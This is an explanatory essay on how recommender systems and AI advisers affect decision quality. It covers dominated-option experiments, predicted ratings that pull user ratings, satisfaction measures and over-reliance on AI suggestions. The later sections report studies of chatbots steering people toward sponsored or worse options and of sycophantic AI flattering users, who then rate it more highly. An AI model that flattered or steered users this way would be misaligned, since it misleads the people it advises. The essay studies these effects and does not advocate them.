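| Standard | Compared with the page (A and D) | Compared with the shop (A, B and D) |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Good: A doesn't dominate D | Bad: B dominates D |
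| Stated weights | Good: D beats A by $100 | Bad: D trails B by $200 |
| Consistency | One purchase can't fail | One purchase can't fail |
| Results | The battery lasts 11 hours, as advertised | B would have lasted 12 hours and cost $50 less |
| Switching | Keeps D if offered A | Switches if offered B |
| Regret | None | Possible, if the traveler hears about B |
| Satisfaction | Five stars | Unknown |

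A simple identity separates the loss that occurs before the person chooses from the loss that occurs while they are choosing:

total shortfall = (best in catalogue − best shown) + (best shown − chosen)

The value of the best item shown is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels, leaving the value of the best item in the catalogue minus the value of the chosen item. We can call the first bracket the display shortfall and the second the choice shortfall. Neither can be negative, as long as "shown" covers everything the person saw, including items they found by searching.

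Suppose the best item in a catalogue is worth 90 to a person, the best one on the page is worth 75, and they choose one worth 70. The total shortfall is 20, of which 15 is display shortfall and 5 is choice shortfall. Even the best choice from that page would have left three quarters of the shortfall. The traveler's total shortfall is $200, all of it display shortfall.

An experiment that measures only the choice shortfall can therefore be misleading. Suppose the service lengthens the list, so the best item shown is now worth 85. The person has more trouble comparing the items on the longer list and picks one worth 73. The choice shortfall has risen from 5 to 12, but the total has fallen from 20 to 17, so the person is better off despite choosing less well from the list.

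The person choosing can't easily notice the display shortfall, because they can compare their item with the others on the page but would have to search elsewhere to learn what was missing. UBC's *Personalized online product recommendations may be more deceptive than they seem* (2018) describes research suggesting that some recommendations discourage this search. Bo Xiao and Izak Benbasat studied shopping sites that put promoted products first. When the biased recommendations appeared to match the shopper's own search, people chose lower-quality products but felt more confident. When the site presented the same kind of recommendations as popular products, people were more likely to look beyond the first few pages. Shoppers were largely unaware of the bias.

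People often miss steering even when it is visible. When Salvi and colleagues had chatbots argue for sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, but only 22.3% reported noticing any bias. It should be even harder to notice that a good book never came up.

Some people suspect that a system is hiding things, but they can't tell how much they are missing. The example critiquing tool showed only seven apartments at a time, and many participants in Pu and colleagues' study complained that its search engine was hiding something. When the researchers let people scroll through all 50 in a follow-up trial, many scrolled down briefly, but only one chose an apartment outside the original seven.

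A large shortfall doesn't prove that a recommender did harm, because the recommender's benefit depends on what the person would have chosen without it. If the best item is worth 90 and someone picks one worth 70, the shortfall is 20. They still gained 10 if they would otherwise have picked an item worth 60, but they lost 10 if they would have picked one worth 80. Uğurel and Yabe call both kinds of comparison regret. Their formula subtracts the value of the recommended activity from that of the best one available, which equals the shortfall if the person follows the recommendation. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe regret as a comparison with what the person would have chosen independently.

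Uğurel and Yabe use a simulation because once a system has recommended something, no one can observe what the person would have chosen independently. A randomized experiment can estimate the average benefit of recommendations, but only if the researcher has a standard for judging the choices.

### Two experiments with dominated options

*Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments* (Häubl and Trifts, 2000) tested two decision aids in a simulated online store. One was a recommendation agent, which produced a personalized list of products after shoppers entered how important each attribute was and the lowest level they would accept. The other was a table for comparing selected products side by side.

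Reisen and Hoffrage report that 7% of people who used the recommendation agent chose a dominated product, compared with 35% of those without assistance. When given the chance to switch products after buying, 21% of those who used the agent did so, compared with 60% of the others. Those who used the agent also put less effort into searching. The comparison table improved only some of the measures of decision quality.

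The weighted additive rule helps explain why an agent of this kind prevents such mistakes. If every weight is positive, a dominating product always scores higher than the product it dominates. B will rank above D whether the shopper cares mostly about price or battery life, so D can't come first even if the weights are badly chosen.

Banker and Khetani (2019), in *Algorithm Overdependence*, found that recommendations can also cause these mistakes. Participants answered questions about their preferences and then watched a waiting screen while a system appeared to process their answers. In fact, the answers made no difference. The researchers decided at random whether the system would recommend dominated products or the better ones. The table shows how many people chose a dominated product:

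| Products | People | Dominated products recommended | Better products recommended | No recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable chargers | 157 | 49% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| Portable chargers, online sample | 533 | 45% | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| Headphones | 143 | 32% | 2.9% | Not tested |

Lack of attention or effort alone does not explain the mistakes. In the larger charger experiment, bad recommendations had a similar effect on people who saw two attributes for each product and people who saw nine. In the headphone experiment, some participants chose a pair before they saw any recommendation. Among those who then got a bad recommendation, the share choosing the better headphones fell from 77% to 60%. Switching is therefore an unreliable sign that the first choice was poor.

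Participants who followed bad advice may have thought the system knew something the product descriptions left out, such as how often a charger breaks. Some might also have taken a higher price as a sign of quality, so Banker and Khetani gave all the headphones the same price. Participants could still have believed that the system had extra information. Following a recommendation can be sensible if it contains such information, but in these experiments it contained none, and people who trusted it did worse.

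Earlier research had sometimes found the opposite reaction. In a study by Fitzsimons and Lehmann, cited by Banker and Khetani, people were 23% more likely to choose the better option after an expert recommended a dominated one. Banker and Khetani suggest that people defer to an algorithm when they think it knows more about the products than they do. In both charger experiments and the headphone experiment, people who picked the dominated product were less confident in their choice than those who didn't.

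Another of their experiments had no dominated option, which makes its evidence much weaker. Participants imagined having a muscle injury and chose among five kinds of treatment. The researchers counted a physiotherapist as the inferior choice because medical clinics advise people with continuing pain to see a physician, and because few people in a separate test chose the physiotherapist without a recommendation. But a person might reasonably prefer a physiotherapist, so that choice is harder to call a mistake than buying a dominated charger.

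### Why the results are compatible

Häubl and Trifts's agent based its recommendations on what shoppers said they wanted, while Banker and Khetani's system did not use what people said and often recommended a worse option. People tended to follow the recommendations in both studies, so the quality of their decisions depended on the quality of the advice.

The difficulty of the task also differed. In the simulated store, 35% of people without help chose a dominated product, which left much room for improvement. The charger experiments showed six products on one page, and fewer than 10% of people without help chose a dominated one. Good recommendations there could therefore improve choices very little, while bad ones could make them much worse. The two studies also used different products and interfaces, so the percentages don't show whether people respond more strongly to good advice or to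 bad.

The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports an online experiment in which participants chose between two investment providers and earned more if they chose well. The researchers set the fees so that one provider would leave the participant with more money however the market performed. Without advice, about 64% chose the better provider. The share rose to about 87% when an AI chatbot recommended the better provider, and fell to about 34% when the researchers told the same AI to recommend the worse one. Disclosing the conflict of interest offered little protection.

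Bad advice reduced the share of good decisions by a similar proportion in both sets of experiments. In Bayreuth, the share choosing well fell from 64% to about 34%, a relative drop of just under half. In the two charger experiments, the relative drop was a little over 40%. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that Banker and Khetani's findings are not limited to chargers or to the recommender systems of 2019.

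However, people don't follow advice on everything. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants to make a donation decision after talking to an AI chatbot or another person, or after getting no advice. Participants judged the AI advisers to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donation decisions didn't differ between the groups. People may hold firmer views about giving than about an unfamiliar charger. The donation decision also had no dominated option, so even if the advice had changed what people gave, the researchers would have needed another standard to judge whether the change was an improvement.

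## Do ratings given afterwards reveal what people liked?

People know more about a film after watching it, or a laptop after using it for a month, than they did when they chose it. Services therefore tend to treat ratings given after use as "ground truth", the correct answers that engineers compare with a model's predictions. If the model predicted 4.0 stars and the person gives 3.0, the error is 1.0. The same ratings then help train the next version of the model.

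Both uses assume that a rating depends only on what the person thought of the item, not on the prediction the system showed them. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, review evidence that this assumption often fails. They use the term "preference pollution" for the shift in a person's rating caused by seeing the system's predicted rating. Collecting ratings from a random sample of viewers would make the data more representative, but the system's predictions could still have shifted every rating.

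Ratings also vary for ordinary reasons, such as mood. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1,444 cases in which a MovieLens member rated the same film twice, typically about three years apart. The two ratings were identical 49% of the time, and their correlation was 0.86. Unlike this random variation, a pull toward the predicted rating doesn't cancel out over many ratings, because it always makes the system look more accurate than it is.

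### Raising and lowering the prediction

Comparing predictions with ratings can't show whether seeing a prediction influenced the rating, since a good prediction should match the rating anyway. Researchers have to change the displayed number at random and see whether the ratings change with it.

In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked people to re-rate films they had already seen and rated. People who saw no prediction gave ratings highly consistent with their original ones. When the researchers displayed a "prediction" set one point above or below the original rating, people tended to move their rating in that direction. But they were rating the films from memory, so they may have used the number to fill gaps in what they remembered.

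Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang ran three laboratory experiments on new experiences. They described the experiments in a 2011 workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, and a 2013 journal article, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*

In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Some read that the system predicted they would give it 1.5 stars out of 5, and others read that it predicted 4.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. Among people who saw a prediction before watching, those shown 4.5 gave the episode 3.48 stars on average and those shown 1.5 gave it 2.78. People who saw no prediction gave it 3.22.

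In the second experiment, a real recommender system picked a show that each of 197 people hadn't seen. Some people saw the system's actual prediction of their rating, some saw a number 1.5 stars too high or too low, and some saw no prediction. Because people watched different shows, the researchers measured how far each rating was from the actual prediction. Ratings were 0.40 stars above it in the high group and 0.12 below it in the low group. Displaying the actual prediction made no difference to the average rating, compared with displaying nothing. This doesn't rule out a pull toward the actual predictions, because if some were too high and others too low, the effects would cancel out in the average.

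In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes so that the system could learn their taste. They then rated 40 more while seeing the system's predicted ratings, 30 of which the researchers had raised or lowered by 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 stars. For each star of manipulation, people's ratings moved about 0.35 stars in the same direction. The effect was roughly linear, so people did not discount the predictions more when they were further off. The correlation between the manipulation and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but varied widely, from −0.27 to 0.87.

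In all three experiments, the highest and lowest displayed ratings were three stars apart, so the results can go on one scale:

| Experiment | People compared | Gap between high and low groups | Shift per displayed star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, number shown before viewing | 60 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, number shown after viewing | 57 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Various TV shows, real predictions altered | 98 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
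| Jokes, real predictions altered | 61 (each saw both) | 1.06 | 0.35 |

The 2022 review puts the effect at 0.35 stars, but that figure comes from the jokes, and the shifts for TV shows were about half to two-thirds as large. People may have relied on the number more when they rated dozens of jokes in a row than when they rated a single episode.

### What people will pay

Participants in a laboratory lose nothing by rating carelessly, so the same four researchers also ran experiments with money. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), participants saw songs with predicted ratings and could buy them by naming a price of up to 99 cents. According to the review, each extra star raised the price people were willing to pay by almost 20%.

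There were also three of these experiments. In the first, the displayed ratings were random; in the second, they were real predictions that the researchers had altered; and in the third, people had to listen to a sample of each song immediately before naming a price. The paper's online appendix shows that the price people named rose by about 3.5, 2.2 and 2.0 cents per displayed star, respectively. A percentage version of the analysis implies increases of roughly 18%, 13% and 10%, so "almost 20%" describes the first experiment better than the other two.

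People's own tastes influenced the price more than the random number did. The best available estimate of those tastes was the system's real prediction, which the random number had replaced on the screen. In the first experiment, each extra star in that prediction went with an extra 6.3 cents. The random number still had more than half as much influence on the price.

Paying more for a highly rated song you haven't heard is sensible if you believe the rating. It is harder to justify after listening, though a sample may not tell you whether you will still like the song in a month. When people had to listen first, higher ratings raised what they would pay by about as much as in the second experiment, so hearing the song did little to reduce the rating's influence.

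### An error that looks smaller than it is

The following case is an illustration. An item is truly worth 3.0 stars to a user, but the system displays a prediction of 4.0. If the pull is 0.35, as for the jokes, the user's rating is:

rating = true value + 0.35 × (displayed prediction − true value) = 3.0 + 0.35 × 1.0 = 3.35

The system's measured error is 4.0 − 3.35, or 0.65 stars, while its real error is 1.0 stars. The measured error is 35% smaller than the real one, although the prediction was no better. Engineers often square the errors before averaging them, which makes the gap 58%.

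This can make engineers choose the wrong system. Suppose a rival system, whose predictions the user never saw, predicted 2.5 stars for the same item. Its real error is 0.5, half that of the displayed system. But measured against the rating of 3.35, the rival is off by 0.85 and the displayed system by 0.65, so the worse system looks more accurate.

A company could also exploit this effect to promote a product. If it raises the displayed prediction by a star, real customers will give somewhat higher ratings, which will seem to confirm the inflated prediction.

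The next version of the model is then trained on 3.35 as this user's rating of the item. *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* simulated what happens as such ratings accumulate. Predictions became less accurate over time, and people consumed less relevant and less diverse items. When the pull was already large, doubling it more than doubled the harm, and the harm was greater for less popular items. The simulation assumed that the pull exists, so it is evidence about the consequences but doesn't measure how strong the pull is on a real service.

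### Why ratings move

A high prediction might improve the experience itself, for example by putting viewers in the mood to laugh. Psychologists call this priming. If priming were the whole explanation, a rating of 3.35 would accurately reflect how much the person enjoyed the item, and the prediction would be partly self-fulfilling.

The sitcom experiment counts against this. Some people saw the number only after the episode had ended, too late to affect their enjoyment of it. Their ratings still differed by 0.55 stars, compared with 0.70 for people who saw it beforehand. Most of the shift therefore seems to occur when people turn the experience into a rating. But each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate additional effect of priming.

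Another explanation is uncertain memory. Someone who can't remember how much they liked a film may start from the displayed number and adjust it until they reach a rating that seems plausible. If they start higher, they will stop at a higher rating. This is the usual account of anchoring, and it fits the films that people had seen long before. It works less well for an episode or song that has just ended. Some uncertainty could remain even then, because a person may be sure that a joke was funny without knowing whether it deserves 3 stars or 3.5. The number could also affect which parts of the experience people recall, so that a low prediction reminds them of the scenes they disliked.

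People may also trust the system and treat its prediction as evidence about their own taste. To test this, the researchers told some sitcom viewers that the system was at an early stage and that its prediction was tentative. The gap between the high and low groups fell by 0.45 stars to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the perceived reliability of the system matters. That is plausible, but the fall could be due to chance, because its standard error, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.35 stars.

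Trust also can't explain why the format of a prediction matters. A person who uses a prediction only as information should respond equally to a number and to a bar of matching length, but people responded more to numbers. The prediction doesn't have to be personalized, either. The review by Adomavicius and colleagues describes an experiment with jokes in which the average rating from other users shifted people's ratings about as much as a personalized prediction did. Showing both together had no more effect than showing either alone.

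The last explanation is that the prediction and the rating use the same scale. When people see a prediction in stars above a question that asks for stars, they can partly copy the prediction. This contributes to the effect, but it can't be the whole cause, because predictions in stars also changed the prices people offered in cents.

### Changing the display

If matching scales and numbers strengthen the pull of a predicted rating, displaying the prediction differently might weaken it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, tested seven display designs using jokes. They raised some predictions by one star, lowered others by one star, and compared the ratings people gave. The gap between the two sets of ratings would be about zero if the predictions had no pull, and two stars if people copied them.

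| Display | Gap between ratings, in stars |
|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Binary | 0.45 |

None of the seven displays removed the effect. It was smaller with graphics than with numbers, but making the prediction vaguer did not detectably reduce it. The effect was smallest with the binary display, which could show only two verdicts and so gave people less information about how much they would like the joke.

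In these tests, people always answered with a number. Graphics may have had an advantage because people process pictures differently, or because a picture is harder to copy into a numerical answer. A second experiment separated these explanations by also varying the answer format. The gap was 0.79 stars when the display and answer were both numerical, and 0.70 when both were graphical. It was smaller when the formats differed, at 0.49 for a graphical display with a numerical answer and 0.55 for the reverse. So a service that switched both its predictions and its rating form to sliding bars would probably gain little. Adomavicius and colleagues describe the advantage of graphics, apart from any mismatch, as the less stable finding.

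Removing the visible ratings worked better. The review reports that ranked lists without predicted ratings, which many services use, caused no discernible shift in how people later rated the items. When the lists included predicted ratings, the usual effect returned. This suggests that most or all of the effect comes from seeing the number, not from being told that an item suits them. The comparison was less direct than in the other experiments. No one would believe a list of the worst items for them, so the researchers compared lists labeled as top recommendations with lists without that label.

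Hiding the predicted rating also has a drawback, because it can help people choose. A viewer can see from a ranked list that one film should suit them better than another, but not whether either is likely to be any good. Netflix has replaced predicted stars with a percentage match and asks people for a thumbs up or down. People still see a number, but it is no longer on the same scale as the rating they give. The review lists this design as one that researchers have yet to test.

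### Correcting the ratings afterwards

A service that has already collected polluted ratings could try to reverse the pull. If it logged the displayed prediction and knew the size of the pull, it could rearrange the formula from the illustration:

true value = (rating − 0.35 × displayed prediction) / 0.65 = (3.35 − 1.40) / 0.65 = 3.0

However, the pull varies between people and between displays. Another user might ignore predictions and think the item is worth 3.35 stars. The formula would lower that rating to 3.0 too, introducing an error, because the ratings alone don't show which user was influenced by the prediction.

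*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) therefore emphasizes preventing the bias when the service collects the ratings. *Longitudinal Impact* similarly finds that corrections based only on past ratings are unlikely to work, and proposes two methods that use additional information a platform could gather. One obvious example of such information is a sample of ratings from people who saw no prediction.

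### Ratings given much later

In the TV and joke experiments, people gave their ratings within minutes of seeing the prediction, whereas a laptop buyer may write a review after three months. According to the 2022 review, researchers had done little to find out whether the effect lasts for a day, a week or a month.

One music experiment suggests that the effect of seeing a predicted rating might fade. In *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013), people saw recommended artists with various explanations, such as how popular an artist was overall or among their friends. A few days later, they listened to the artists and rated them. The type of explanation made no significant difference to these ratings. But the explanations weren't predicted ratings, and a popularity count doesn't give people a star rating to copy.

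Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied 551 ratings of 389 films on MovieLens, a site that shows predicted ratings next to films. Members gave each rating at least a day, and typically about two months, after saying how much they expected to like the film. The site's predictions had a correlation of only 0.34 with the eventual ratings and were too high by 0.51 stars on average, so members were not just repeating the site's number. But no one altered the predictions at random, so these figures can't show how much the predictions influenced the ratings. If that influence had faded completely, the predictions were 0.51 stars too high on average. If it still moved ratings 35% of the way from members' true opinions towards the predictions, the predictions were about 0.78 stars too high, and comparing them with the ratings missed about a third of the error.

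The members' own expectations did much better, with a correlation of 0.69, but people might also stick to a number they had given themselves. Chen, Zheng and Zhu checked this using 238 cases in which a member said they hadn't seen a film but had rated it at least a month earlier, typically about four years. The expectations can't have influenced those old ratings, yet the correlation between them was 0.67. So people seem to have real knowledge of what they will like, and a service that asks them before showing its prediction gets evidence that the prediction hasn't influenced.

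Even if people forget a prediction within days, their ratings may not be independent of it. In screenshots from the appendix to the display experiments, IMDb, Netflix and Rotten Tomatoes displayed the site's rating next to where users entered their own. Sitcom viewers who saw a number only after the episode also shifted their ratings toward it, so a reviewer who has forgotten an earlier prediction could still be influenced by the one on the review page.

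## Does a satisfied user mean a good decision?

If a service hid its predicted ratings, they could not pull people's reported satisfaction up or down, but that satisfaction might still be poor evidence that people had made good decisions. Someone may be satisfied because the item is good, because the website was pleasant to use, or because they are easy to please. They may also be satisfied only because they don't know about a better item.

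### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers usually use questionnaires to measure satisfaction. *Explaining the user experience of recommender systems* (Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues, 2012) describes how changes to the algorithm or interface can affect it. People may or may not notice a change, such as more varied recommendations. If they do, it may affect how they feel about the system, the process of choosing and the item they chose. The questionnaires cover both what people noticed and how they feel, so if a better algorithm doesn't make people happier, researchers can see whether people didn't notice the improvement or noticed it but felt no happier.

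Knijnenburg and colleagues leave the exact questions to each researcher. Pu, Chen and Hu, in *A User-Centric Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems* (2011), provide a ready-made set of 32, called ResQue. People answer each one on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *CRS-Que*, later built on it to evaluate recommenders that hold a conversation. Here are five of the original statements:

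| Topic | Statement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | "The items recommended to me matched my interests." |
| Ease of use | "I easily found the recommended items." |
| Usefulness | "The recommender helped me find the ideal item." |
| Confidence | "The recommender made me more confident about my selection/decision." |
| Satisfaction | "Overall, I am satisfied with the recommender." |

All 32 statements concern what people perceive, feel or intend. Pu and colleagues propose judging the quality of a decision by how certain the person is that they chose correctly. By that measure, the traveler who bought laptop D without seeing B made an excellent decision. The traveler could also strongly agree that the shop helped them find the ideal laptop.

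Confidence gives some indication of decision quality, since people who picked dominated products in Banker and Khetani's experiments were less sure of their choices. But in Pu, Chen and Kumar's apartment study, more people felt sure of their answers when using the tool that led to more mistakes.

Pu and colleagues tested ResQue on 239 people, each of whom rated a site they already used, such as Amazon or YouTube. Their statistical model of the answers gives a rough idea of how much the look of a site matters. It measures changes in standard deviations, a common unit of spread. When people rate the labels and layout one unit higher, they rate ease of use 0.73 units higher. Ease of use is linked to satisfaction directly (0.22), and also indirectly, because people find an easy system more useful (0.30) and are more satisfied with a useful one (0.50). Combining these gives:

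0.73 × (0.22 + 0.30 × 0.50) = 0.27

So in this model, a site with better labels and layout gets a satisfaction score about a quarter of a unit higher, even if it recommends the same items. But each person answered all the questions in one sitting, so someone who was in a good mood or tends to like things may have rated both the layout and the recommender highly, even if neither affected the other.

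### Allowing for people who are easy to please

Schaffer and colleagues tried to separate this tendency from satisfaction with a choice. They recruited 526 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Each person first saw ten films picked at random from a catalogue and said how excited they would be to watch each one, how satisfied they would be with choosing it, how much they would enjoy it and what rating they would give it. The average of these answers was their baseline satisfaction, because the films had not been chosen to suit them.

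Participants then used Movie Miner, a website the researchers had modeled on sites such as IMDb. They rated at least ten films to show their taste, then spent at least 12 minutes picking five to seven films they hadn't seen, from a searchable catalogue or a list of personal recommendations. The researchers then hid the website and asked the same four questions about each chosen film. They also asked about the recommender itself.

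The researchers asked people whether they understood the recommender's suggestions, found them effective, felt in control of them and trusted them. The answers were too similar to separate these four attitudes. Every pair had a correlation of at least 0.95, well above the 0.85 limit the researchers had set for treating two attitudes as distinct. A researcher who reports that a new design improved trust, control and understanding may therefore have measured the same good feeling three times.

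This problem may be smaller when people rate very different systems. In the ResQue survey, where people rated many sites, the correlation between control and ease of use was about zero. Everyone in Schaffer and colleagues' study used the same site, so differences in their answers probably came more from the people than from the site.

The researchers combined the four attitudes into a single score for user experience, and compared it with satisfaction with the chosen films in three ways:

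| Measure of satisfaction | Correlation with user experience |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the chosen films | 0.39 |
| The same, after controlling for baseline satisfaction | 0.32 |
| Rise from baseline to the chosen films | 0.06 |

The last figure is not statistically significant. An invented example shows how the link can disappear. Ana gives random films an average of 4 out of 7 and her chosen films a 6, while Ben gives random films a 2 and his chosen films a 4. Ana likes the website more than Ben does, and she is also happier with her chosen films. But both of them rated their chosen films two points higher than the random ones, so liking the website made no difference to the increase. Similarly, in the study, user experience correlated almost as strongly with satisfaction with random films (0.33) as with satisfaction with chosen films (0.39).

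Schaffer and colleagues conclude that satisfaction, measured as a rise over the baseline, is independent of user experience. This conclusion calls for caution because, in the middle row of the table, people who liked the system more still tended to be happier with their films than others with the same baseline. The rise tended to be much smaller for people with a high baseline, perhaps because they were already near the top of the scale. These people also tended to like the system more, so their lack of room to rise could be hiding part of the link between satisfaction and user experience.

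A baseline takes time to collect, so the researchers suggest a shortcut: asking people beforehand how satisfied they expect to be with the recommendations. Researchers can use the answers as a statistical control, but not as a replacement for the baseline, because the two had a correlation of only 0.22. People's average star ratings were almost useless for this purpose, so a service can't tell from rating histories who is easy to please. A service that randomly assigns people to two versions of a site needs a baseline less, because each version will get a similar share of people who are easy to please. But if one version puts people in a better mood, the people using it may still give higher marks to the same films.

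The study's main limitation is that nobody watched the films. Participants predicted how much they would enjoy them, so the results can't show whether they chose films they would actually like. Such predictions can be informative, as MovieLens members' predictions were. But even perfect predictions for the chosen films wouldn't show whether the catalogue held better ones.

### Liking help and catching its mistakes

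When a question has a right answer, researchers can compare how much people like a form of help with how well they answer when using it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether the fat content was above a certain percentage. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right 75% of the time.

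The AI explained its suggestions in two ways, and 65 people used both. One explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized, and the other showed four plates of food it had classed as similar. If the AI had misidentified churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, a person could notice that the four plates looked wrong.

| | Ingredient list | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|
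| Share of people who preferred it | 63% | 37% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Most people also trusted the AI more and found it more helpful when the explanation was the ingredient list, although they caught more of its mistakes when the explanation was the similar plates. A company that chose between the explanations by asking users would have picked the one that left more errors uncorrected.

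It would not have made people's answers noticeably worse overall, though. Because the AI was right three times out of four, the figures in the table work out at about 73% correct with the ingredient list and 74% with the similar plates, and the difference was not significant. Both are well above the 46% that people got right without the AI. The choice between the list and the plates would matter more with a less reliable AI. If it had been wrong half the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have got about 65% right with the list and 71% with the plates.

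Preferences also depended on the task. In another experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would say instead of judging the meals themselves, and 62% preferred the similar plates. A researcher who chose an explanation based on this easier test would have reached the opposite conclusion about what people like.

### Making people think first

If people accept an AI's suggestions too readily, a designer could make them think before they see one. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. In one, people had to click a button to see the suggestion. In another, they gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the suggestion. In the last, they waited 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image. The researchers compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

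People looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. They then chose a replacement that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavor. The AI was again right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
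| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when the AI was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient and best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The designs that made people think reduced over-reliance, the rate at which people followed the AI when it was wrong, from 64% to 48%. When the AI was wrong, people still did far better with no AI.

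Across all questions, the researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of design on any of their measures, though they had expected thinking first to improve overall accuracy. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the designs that made them think first. People who thought first seem to have rejected more bad suggestions, but also a few more good ones. Since good suggestions were three times as common, the gains and losses nearly canceled out.

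On average, people rated the designs that made them think slightly lower for trust (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5) and preference (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They did find these designs significantly more complex. According to the paper's abstract, people gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, but the ratings are less clear than that suggests.

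Better evidence for a conflict is that people who trusted or preferred a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. For trust, this result is partly inevitable, because people who trust an AI more follow it more often and so make more mistakes when it is wrong. Trusting this AI was also fairly sensible, since it picked the right ingredient 75% of the time, compared with only 42% for people without it.

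The conflict was clearest among people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition" and measure with a short questionnaire. In the half of the sample that scored higher on this trait, the designs that made people think raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong, yet people trusted and preferred those designs significantly less. The other half gained less and rated both kinds of design about the same. If a company dropped the demanding designs because of complaints, it would be responding mainly to the people those designs helped most.

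### Why satisfaction can miss a poor decision

One reason is that an easy task can feel like a successful one. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 education study in which students preferred passive lectures and thought they learned more from them, but tests showed that they learned more from active classes. Similarly, a review by Xiao and Benbasat, summarized by Pu and colleagues, found that asking shoppers explicitly about their preferences led to better decisions but took more effort. Shoppers remember that effort, though they may never find out that their decisions were better.

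The 2020 experiment doesn't fit this explanation neatly. People who had to predict the AI's answers said the ingredient lists took more thought than the similar plates, but people who judged the meals themselves preferred the lists. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that these people skipped the demanding explanations and followed the AI, or thought the AI was more competent because its explanations looked harder to understand. If so, people may like an explanation because it saves them from thinking, even if understanding it would take more work.

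People are also good at justifying choices they have already made. In a 2005 choice blindness experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps, and many explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. The same group later found that shoppers often failed to notice when researchers swapped two jams they had just tasted.

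A good explanation is therefore weak evidence that someone chose for the reasons they give. If a shopper bought laptop B because D made it look good, they may sincerely say they wanted long battery life. But the experiments involved quick choices with little at stake, and a shopper would surely notice if the shop delivered the wrong laptop. The experiments also don't show that people would have been equally happy with any option, because someone can explain a choice and still be unhappy with it later.

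The last reason applies even if the person makes no error, because they can't be disappointed by an option they never saw. If the shop removed B from its page, its satisfaction scores might not change, because D would still work as advertised.

### Advice that flatters

AI assistants make these problems more pressing because they can flatter people or agree with them too readily, which researchers call "sycophancy". In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people on advice about personal conflicts. In both, people rated the quality of flattering advice about 9% higher. The published version (2026) adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 people, and puts the increase at 9% to 15%.

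In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in the place of someone whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either supported or disapproved of that person's actions. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical AI, over eight rounds of messages. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

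These results are good evidence that approval is a poor guide to whether advice is balanced, but weaker evidence that people made bad decisions. In the imagined conflicts, participants' judgments could at least be compared with the forum's verdict, and flattering advice moved them away from it. In the real conflicts, no outsider judged who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. The researchers also measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

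The AI that didn't flatter people disapproved of their actions, so part of the difference may also come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one, which presented several points of view without taking sides. In a study of 1,099 people discussing conflicts, one conversation with a flattering AI didn't make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI. These measures differ from willingness to apologize, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but together they suggest that the harm depends on what kind of reply the flattery replaces.

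Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try a flattering AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, without labels. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

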